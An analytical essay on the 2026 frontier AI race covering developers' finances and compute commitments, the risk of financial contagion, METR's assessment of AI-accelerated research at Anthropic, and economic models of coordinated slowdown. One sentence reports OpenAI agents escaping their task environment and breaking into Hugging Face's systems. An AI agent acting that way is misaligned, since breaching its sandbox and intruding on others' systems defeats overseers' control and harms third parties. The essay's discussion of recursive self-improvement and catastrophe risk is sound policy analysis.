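Both leading developers spend far more on research than their current models are likely to earn back. This is reasonable if they expect the market to keep growing, or if they expect one of them to reach a decisive capability first. Both beliefs lead to the same budget while sales are rising, so it is hard to tell from the budgets which one a developer holds. In a long slump, a developer competing for recurring sales should cut its research, while one that expects a decisive capability should keep spending for as long as it can find the money. Two months of flat sales at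 OpenAI are too few to tell which applies there.

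## When money runs out and developers drop out

A developer whose models don't yet earn enough to fund its research needs money from somewhere else. It can use profits from another business, sell shares, borrow, or accept investment from the companies that supply its chips. Each source can fail for its own reasons, but all of them ultimately depend on customers buying more AI.

### Customers can leave sooner than developers can

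Anthropic's revenue already covers most of its costs, but few of its customers have committed to keep buying. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. By October, it had committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, 44 times as much, and it must pay for much of that whether or not it uses it. It now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum.

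Anthropic's total commitments in November were even larger. The table shows each company's sales alongside Anthropic's commitments and OpenAI's forecast of its own compute spending, as Parekh reports it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Future compute | $901 billion in purchase commitments and leases | about $750 billion forecast through 2030 |
| Annualized revenue, autumn 2026 | about $81 billion | about $50 billion |
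| Future compute in years of current revenue | 11 | 15 |

Anthropic's total consists almost entirely of computing contracts and leases, and the largest deals, with Amazon and Google, run for about ten years, while OpenAI's total is a plan for a shorter period, and the company could still cut it. If the plan includes the roughly $50 billion for 2026, the other four years average $175 billion, three and a half times OpenAI's current annual sales.

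Some contracts are also less binding than they look. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, up to $45 billion in all. But either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is certain at any time.

Anthropic could run short of money even if it kept all its customers. In the third quarter, it had about $5.2 billion left after paying for compute and staff. Cutting all its prices by 20%, as it later did for Fable, would have wiped out about two thirds of that if sales volume had stayed the same.

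### Cash from other businesses

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can pay for data centres with profits from shopping, advertising and software. In July, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put big technology companies' capital spending for the year at $745 billion. Fortune's October figures were about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Some of this spending supports the frontier developers, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computers to Anthropic.

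The same four companies and Oracle have promised far more for later years. Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion of future commitments in late October, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion. Future leases, some 30 years long, made up $1.3 trillion of the total. The total also includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware.

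Even very profitable companies have begun to spend more than they take in. Free cash flow, the cash a business has left after its capital spending, is now negative at Alphabet and Meta. Oracle's turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to be positive again in 2028. According to ITHome's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* ("AI construction sets off an arms race", 2026), Oracle plans to pay less up front by getting financing from suppliers and advance payments from customers.

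A company with large profits can keep spending when its free cash flow is negative, because it can borrow. But a fall in advertising sales would both leave Meta or Alphabet with less cash and make lenders warier. Sonali Basak, an investment strategist, told Axios that the important question for Musk and Zuckerberg is whether AI can help the core businesses that paid for their comeback. If it can't, those businesses have less reason to keep paying for it. Stopping would also take years to save much money. A little under half of Meta's commitments are for data-centre leases that haven't started yet.

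### Shareholders and suppliers

Investors were still willing to pay a great deal for Anthropic's shares in November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each (Oreskovic, 2026), above the range it had set, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. It received about $91.6 billion from the public sale and $26 billion from a private one (Anthropic, 2026). The two sums together would pay for about three years of compute at the third quarter's rate.

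But investors' enthusiasm had limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that people had earlier expected a $2 trillion valuation, and that OpenAI had cut the valuation it sought from private investors to $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI depends on investors more than Anthropic does. 心怡 cites an internal forecast that OpenAI would use up about $218 billion between 2026 and 2029 before its cash flow turned positive in 2030. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, raising that much would mean selling about 17% of the company. If the valuation halved, OpenAI would have to sell 35%. Existing shareholders would own a shrinking share of a less valuable company, and at some point new investors would refuse to buy.

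Shareholders can't easily order Anthropic to spend less. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust that can appoint most of the board. Unhappy investors can still sell their shares, which makes the next round of fundraising more expensive.

The buyers in the $26 billion private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. All of them make AI hardware or rent it out, so some of their investment may come back to them as sales. Their shares carry no votes.

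A chip maker can gain from financing its customer. Suppose it invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. If the chip maker had no other buyer for those chips, it has paid only $4 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. If other buyers would have paid the same price for the chips, the shares cost it the full $10 billion. Suppliers therefore have the most reason to finance their customers when other demand is weak. But weak demand also reduces suppliers' profits, so a long slump would end this support. If the developer failed, the chip maker would lose both its investment and a customer.

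### How one shortfall could spread

Lenders are financing a growing share of the expansion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. About half of the money would come from outside the companies building it, mostly as debt.

A year later, the Bank expected the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also estimated the hyperscalers' total debts and commitments at just over $4 trillion. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft,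 Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

The $4 trillion combines existing debt with leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). It therefore overlaps with Bloomberg's $3 trillion, and the two figures shouldn't be added together. The $4 trillion also isn't a forecast of losses.

Much of the borrowing is done through special-purpose vehicles, companies that exist to own a particular project. Suppose one of them raises $2 billion from shareholders and borrows $8 billion to build a $10 billion data centre, which it rents to an AI developer. The developer then runs out of money, and the only new tenant offers half the rent. If the data centre is now worth $5 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose $3 billion. If a hyperscaler has guaranteed the lease, it has to make up the missing rent, even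 though the debt never appeared on its balance sheet.

A real shortfall at Anthropic could spread in a similar way. In August, Anthropic signed contracts with two smaller cloud companies, Lambda and Nscale, that Parekh values at $80 billion. If Anthropic couldn't pay, the two companies would have trouble replacing such a large customer and might struggle to repay their lenders. They would probably buy fewer Nvidia chips, just as Nvidia's shares in Anthropic were losing value. Broadcom, which has backstopped a $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic, might have to cover some of Anthropic's obligations. The Bank describes how the damage could then spread beyond the AI industry, as investors who had lost money on shares sold other assets, including government bonds, to reduce their borrowing.

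The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is becoming more likely to spread to others. Lenders may not know how much they stand to lose if several of their loans depend on the same developer.

There has already been a small test, in the week of Anthropic's listing, when companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value, though their shares later recovered some of it. The Bank found that the effects on other markets had been limited and that the UK financial system had been resilient. But investors were demanding higher interest from AI borrowers with weaker credit ratings.

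### Rising revenue and spare chips

These commitments look less alarming if revenue keeps growing. If Anthropic's $901 billion fell due evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, it would need annual sales of about $155 billion, nearly twice October's rate. At the pace of growth between July and October, sales would reach that level in about nine months.

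That calculation is generous, because some of the contracts are much shorter than ten years and Anthropic is likely to sign more. The company also expects its growth to slow. The argument is weaker for OpenAI, which would need to multiply its sales by three and a half just to cover the average compute bill in its forecast. Its sales were flat in October and November.

A developer can also rent out computers it doesn't need, as SpaceX did when its Grok models fell behind. *The Warring States Period*, an essay for investors from summer 2026, reports that SpaceX was charging Alphabet $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, in addition to the $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic. A commenter estimated that Alphabet was paying about four times the usual price under a five-year contract. Even rents for Nvidia's four-year-old H100 were rising in spring 2026 after a long decline, according to Second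 Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*.

Resale protects a developer whose models fail while the rest of the industry is thriving. It would help much less in a general slump, when many owners would be trying to rent out chips at once. Even a return to the usual price would cut SpaceX's income from a deal like Alphabet's by three quarters. The investors warn in their essay that with the industry's capital spending near $1 trillion a year, any slowdown in revenue could leave hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of capacity unused.

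### Leaving the frontier and coming back

Some developers have already left the race. In January 2025, the Chinese start-up 01.AI, led by Kai-Fu Lee, gave up pre-training very large models, and its team moved to Alibaba's cloud business. 心怡 links the decision to a price war that began in May 2024. Within about two weeks, DeepSeek priced its model at a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's price, Alibaba cut its prices by 97%, and Baidu made its main models free. The large companies could afford this because cheap models brought customers to their cloud services. Start-ups had no such income, and running a model cost them more than their larger rivals charged, so they would lose money on every sale if they matched those prices.

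Prices later recovered. By August 2025, more than 70% of the 17 developers in one survey were raising them, and in February 2026 Z.ai increased its prices by 67% to 100% when it released GLM-5. So a start-up could run out of money during the price war even if its models would have been profitable two years later.

Meta and SpaceX had enough money. In spring 2026, Second Thoughts said there was no obvious reason to believe that Meta would ever produce a leading general-purpose model, and noted that xAI couldn't use one of its own data centres. By July, both companies had released models that brought them back into contention as followers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and SpaceX's Grok 4.5 were still more than 8 points behind Anthropic's best public model on the ECI, or about seven months at the frontier's recent speed. SpaceX narrowed the gap further with Grok 4.6 in August.

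Neither company had really left the race, since both kept their chips and continued to hire or buy what they lacked. SpaceX's two rental deals with Anthropic and Alphabet are worth about $26 billion a year, which it can spend on training new models that compete with theirs.

A developer that stops can return fairly cheaply as a distant follower, but rejoining the leaders would cost far more than keeping up did when it left. Suppose it leaves when a frontier training run costs $100 million. At the rates of progress in *Meek Models*, training an equally good model two years later would cost only about $6.5 million, because chips have improved and knowledge of better methods has spread. But the leaders' budgets would have grown 3.57-fold each year, so a run at the new frontier would cost about $1.3 billion.

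Investors have been more willing to fund challengers than many people expected. *The Warring States Period* reports recent fundraising of $4 billion by Z.ai, over $7 billion by DeepSeek and $2 billion by Moonshot, and its author admits underestimating how much capital challengers could attract. But together the three raised only about a ninth of what Anthropic raised from its listing. They also have trouble earning the money back, because other companies can host their open-weight models and keep much of the revenue.

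Staff may be harder to replace than money. Second Thoughts argues that success at OpenAI and Anthropic attracts talented people, customers and investment, which lead to more success. A start-up that has given its research team to another company has to rebuild all three. Instead of returning to frontier training, it may do better to adapt someone else's open-weight model, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. Dropping out is therefore much more likely to be permanent for a company like 01.AI than for one with a rich parent and its own data centres.

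### When money can't buy more chips

Developers with plenty of money still have to find chips, memory and electricity. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, so unless suppliers are selling it a larger share of the chips, part of the increase must reflect higher prices.

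If the supply of chips is fixed, no developer gains an advantage when all of them raise their spending by the same proportion. Suppose two developers buy a year's entire output, and each gets a share of the chips equal to its share of the spending. If each spends $50 billion, each gets half the chips. If both spend $100 billion, each still gets half but pays twice as much. If only one doubles its budget, it gets two thirds. Each developer therefore has a reason to bid more, and the extra money goes to the chip makers.

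Memory is also running short. Second Thoughts cites an analyst's forecast that AI will take more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. So far, chip makers have served AI by producing less for other customers. Once AI uses most of their capacity, which Second Thoughts expects to happen by 2030 for advanced chips, further growth will require new factories.

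A gigawatt of data-centre capacity uses as much electricity as San Francisco, typically costs more than $50 billion and takes two years or longer to build, according to Parekh. OpenAI has told investors that it plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. At that price, construction would cost at least $1.5 trillion, twice what OpenAI expects to spend on compute over the period. Cloud companies and their lenders would have to fund the rest before collecting rent.

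These shortages slow every developer, but not equally. OpenAI signed many of its contracts before the shortages, and Google designs its own AI chips. Anthropic pays extra for capacity at short notice. Chinese developers face export controls as well.

Even if the shortages did slow everyone equally, followers might stay just as many months behind. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, the follower settled 10 points behind a leader that gained 2 points a month, a lag of five months. If a chip shortage halves both companies' speed and knowledge leaks as before, the gap shrinks to 5 points. But the leader now gains only 1 point a month, so the follower is still five months behind.

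## Whether AI-run research could widen the lead

Chip shortages would slow every developer, but AI systems that do research could speed up the leader more than its followers. Second Thoughts describes the usual story, in which whoever has the best AI uses it to speed up its own research and competitors fall further and further behind. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement. If it became strong enough, each advance would cost the leader less than the last, and the cost ratio r would drop below 1.

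### When faster research becomes cheaper

For a leader, r can be defined as the cost of one advance in capability divided by the cost of the previous advance of the same size. A single, permanent doubling of research speed lowers r but doesn't bring it below 1. Suppose a developer's spending grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute bill does. If each advance takes a year, it costs four times as much as the last, so r is 4. Doubling research speed cuts the time to six months, in which spending doubles, so r falls to 2.

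Research has to keep getting faster for r to fall below 1. In this example, spending still grows fourfold a year, but each advance takes half as long as the one before.

| Advance | Time taken | Cost | Cost ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | $3 billion | – |
| 2 | 6 months | $4 billion | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 months | $3.3 billion | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 months | $2.1 billion | 0.6 |

This schedule is Zeno's series again, so in theory infinitely many advances would take a total of 24 months and cost $15 billion. No developer could follow it to the end, because experiments take time, but even the advances in the first few rows would transform the race.

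### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A leader can pull ahead in capability without gaining any months on its followers. If capability doubles at a steady rate,

ratio of capabilities = 2^(doublings per year × lag in months / 12)

| Lag | One doubling a year | Two doublings a year | Four doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.5 |
| 8 months | 1.59 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

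With a four-month lag, the leader's capability is 1.26 times the follower's if capability doubles once a year, and 1.59 times if it doubles twice a year.

The formula needs a measure of capability that can keep doubling, unlike a test score out of 100. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses effective compute, which is how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's methods, given about three months to adapt them. At the 14-fold annual growth from *Meek Models*, a four-month lag is a 2.4-fold gap in effective compute. If progress were twice as fast, the same lag would be a 5.8-fold gap.

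Whether the lag itself grows depends on whether followers get the same acceleration. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. If the follower's research also doubles in speed once its own AI is that good, the lag stays at four months, although each month now represents twice as much progress. If the follower's research never speeds up, it is eight months behind after a year, and the gap in capability has quadrupled.

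Even a constant lag would matter a great deal on the schedule in the first table. After 18 months, the leader would have completed two advances and a follower four months behind would have completed one. Just over five months later, the leader would have completed five and the follower two.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this feedback has begun comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models, but that METR neither requested nor received access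 to the models themselves.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

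Much of the case depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says these models make it hard to believe that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed, which one could argue from the public models alone. The most recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the drop besides Anthropic pulling away from its rivals. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

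METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. AI mostly helps human researchers and can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even people who had seen this material could interpret much of it in more than one way.

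Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, the company said in the public version of a report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

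In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Cotra reports. In its amended S-1 filing of 10 November, the company said it had done so. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the observed acceleration was already enough to meet the threshold. Mowshowitz reads the original filing as Anthropic telling investors that self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it.

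None of this shows that r has fallen below 1. Anthropic spent more on R&D compute in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so its rate of spending more than doubled while its progress roughly doubled. On METR's central estimate, an advance of a given size therefore came sooner but cost Anthropic at least as much as before.

### Why researchers need to be ten times faster to double progress

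In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence, but it isn't as inconsistent with a mere doubling of progress as it looks. Cotra works backwards from the doubling to the speed-up that researchers would need:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on methods. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
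2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary speed-up may have reached about 10.

Tadepalli's formula gives a similar result. If labour becomes 12 times faster but compute stays fixed, methods improve 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times faster. New ideas becoming harder to find, or optimistic answers in the polls, could explain the rest of the shortfall.

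The third step is the main obstacle to a runaway lead. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Research accelerates further only if each generation of models speeds up researchers by more than enough to offset the added difficulty. If that happens, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In Cotra's calculation, extra labour can partly make up for scarce compute. The limits are tighter if some parts of research have no substitute. In an example from the discussion of Thomas Kwa's post on the forum LessWrong, researchers spend half their time on work other than coding. If that work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double their output.

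Choosing what to try may be such a bottleneck. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because it may take months to find out whether a new research direction works.

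So far, though, these obstacles have held AI back less than some experts expected. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli uses, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

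### Whether followers get the same help

If the leading developer sells its best coding agent, rivals can use it for their own research. Engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Claude to Google's own tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch, according to Second Thoughts. Developers that can't buy access to Claude can get similar help from open-weight models several months later.

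A follower with fewer chips can't run as many copies of the same AI tools as the leader. Epoch AI suggested in April that this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Under Tadepalli's formula, if a leader has ten times a follower's compute and equally productive researchers, its methods improve 10^0.45, or 2.8, times as fast as the follower's. If AI systems did all of the research, and their number grew in proportion to compute, the leader would also have ten times as much labour, and its methods would improve ten times as fast.

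A leader can also keep its best model to itself, so that only its own researchers benefit. In spring 2026, only Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos for their general work, although some outsiders had access for cybersecurity. METR used the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, rather than its release date, because a model can help with research before it is released.

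The value of this secrecy depends on how much knowledge still reaches followers. In the earlier example based on Gan's equations, the follower settled 10 points behind the leader. The table shows how that gap changes with the two developers' research speeds and the share of the gap that leaked knowledge closes each month.

| Case | Leader's speed, points a month | Follower's own speed | Leakage per month | Gap in points | Lag in months |
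|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI helps | 2 | 1 | 10% | 10 | 5 |
| AI doubles both speeds | 4 | 2 | 10% | 20 | 5 |
| AI doubles only the leader's | 4 | 1 | 10% | 30 | 7.5 |
| The same, with half the leakage | 4 | 1 | 5% | 60 | 15 |

Even in the last row, the gap eventually stops growing. A one-time advantage lengthens the lead, but the lead grows indefinitely only if the leader keeps accelerating or leakage stops altogether.

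Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, made the same argument while admitting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If they are right, other developers who learned about Anthropic's methods could use at least some of them.

Withholding a model also gives an equally capable rival the chance to win the customers who would have paid for it. If automated research does widen a lead, the most likely result at first is that Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have unreleased models, pull away from everyone else.

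### Signs of a runaway lead

The clearest sign that AI-run research was widening the lead would be a lag that keeps growing in both months and points. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lag is about 5 points. If everyone's progress doubled in speed, the same four-month lag would be about 9 points, so a larger gap in points could mean only that the whole field was moving faster. One release isn't enough evidence either, since Kimi K3 halved the gap in a month. The trend would have to last through several releases by both leaders and followers, with the leader's models dated from their first use inside the company.

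A second measurement is the leader's R&D spending per point of progress. If that spending per point fell for several advances in a row while the frontier kept rising, r would be below 1. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, outsiders can follow its total spending, but they can't tell how much of it pays for unfinished models.

The earliest signs would appear inside the companies. One is how fast methods improve when experiments get no extra compute, and whether that rate rises with each new internal model. Another is how long followers take to copy a new method after they start using the same research tools. If a leader's methods kept improving faster while copying took at least as long as before, its lead would probably start to grow before any public benchmark showed it. METR has seen Anthropic's estimates of its algorithmic progress but can't publish them.

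## Slowing the race by agreement or regulation

A lead gives a developer time for safety work as well as income. A developer that is two months ahead can test a model for at most two extra months before a rival that keeps up its pace catches up. A developer without a lead falls a week behind for every week it waits. In late November 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a lead over the other on the ECI.

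At the end of that month, Anthropic nevertheless announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this delay very substantial because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

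The frontier has recently advanced by 14 ECI points a year, so a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points, less than the index's margin of error. The commercial cost is easier to see. On OpenRouter, a frontier model's share of revenue typically halves in twelve weeks, so a model whose successor arrives six weeks late loses about 29% of its remaining share during the delay.

A developer can also finish a model and delay only its release. It loses sales, but its staff can start training the next model, so it keeps its technical lead. Either way, how long it can wait without falling behind depends on its closest rival. If all developers waited together, none would fall behind.

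### When two rivals hold back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can start again after a pause. Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

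Until then, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns

profit = e^(αA − βB)

Here α is larger than β, so both firms gain if they advance equally. In the simplest case, the yearly risk of disaster, λ, does not depend on how far the leader is ahead of safety, which leaves three possibilities. The last column uses invented numbers, with α at 0.4, β at 0.3 and safety advancing at half the racing speed.

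| Yearly risk λ | What can last | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 5% |
| Between the two limits | Racing or restraint | 5% to 20% |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not endless racing | Above 20% |

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed that firms get by racing instead of keeping pace with safety. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so a risk smaller than that isn't worth avoiding even for the two of them together. A leader deciding alone has a rival that will race whatever it does, so by slowing down it gives up (1 − g)α, the whole gain from its own progress. When the risk falls between these two values, both firms would be better off holding back, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone. This range widens as β rises, that is, as more of each firm's gain comes at its rival's expense.

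A leader that holds back loses its lead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the leader stops and waits while the follower catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety improves. The leader may get some distance ahead of safety before it stops. If safety is already too far behind, the leader never stops, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while the danger continued.

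Each firm can also deter the other from racing by threatening to race if the other does. But if new models stay secret for a time L, a cheating firm can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out and can respond. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 20% a year, restraint can last if the delay is at most about 5 months when the yearly risk is 6%, or about 28 months when it is 10%. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training it, which would be too long a delay at 6% risk. Above a yearly risk of 20%, restraint can last with any delay.

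This version of the model assumes that a secret AI model is harmless until its release, which is doubtful. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents working on a graded task escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan estimates how much each cause of excess speed matters. In the model, three developers advance from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on research. At a 50% share, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, figures that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A slower transition leaves more time for safety research.

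Developers go too fast for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds, because the other two bear the rest. Each also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize by arriving earlier. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's eventual value (one half). The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. Three developers acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

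| | Compute spent on research | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Taking away the prize for speed removes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If developers already count all the danger they add, taking away the prize removes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the prize and the ignored danger multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger in effect triples the weight of every reason to hurry. Averaged over both orders, competition for the prize explains 65% of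 the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

A research share of 0.06% still allows some research to continue, because compute doubles every six months in the model. By the end of the 69 months, that share is more than a developer's entire stock of compute at the start.

The results depend on the danger being high. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below 12%, spending half of all compute on research isn't rational at any level of competition. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, although those figures aren't specific to a transition at full speed.

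One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't last, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can. Gan's developers choose their research shares once and can't respond if a rival breaks its promise. Real developers can respond, so Gan probably underestimates promises that depend on what others do. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and an agreement among several would be harder to keep.

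### What developers and governments did in 2026

In June, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). By August, the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release (Siegler, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). At the end of November, Amodei was still proposing a new law to make testing mandatory, which suggests that the plan had not become binding.

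In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models from across the industry. Other AI leaders endorsed the idea, but it was still a proposal in August. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter that summer. According to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the letter, which doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

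OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and, days later, announced a mathematical proof by a stronger unreleased model. So the pause didn't keep OpenAI from releasing frontier models for long, though it may have trained both models before the pause began. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that same week that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

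Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, and at that level the two firms in the earlier example would keep racing. But a disaster could end both firms' profits without killing everyone, so the risk relevant to their decision to slow down is higher.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits on speed that companies and governments in democracies agree on, and coordination with China and other authoritarian states. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported the proposal.

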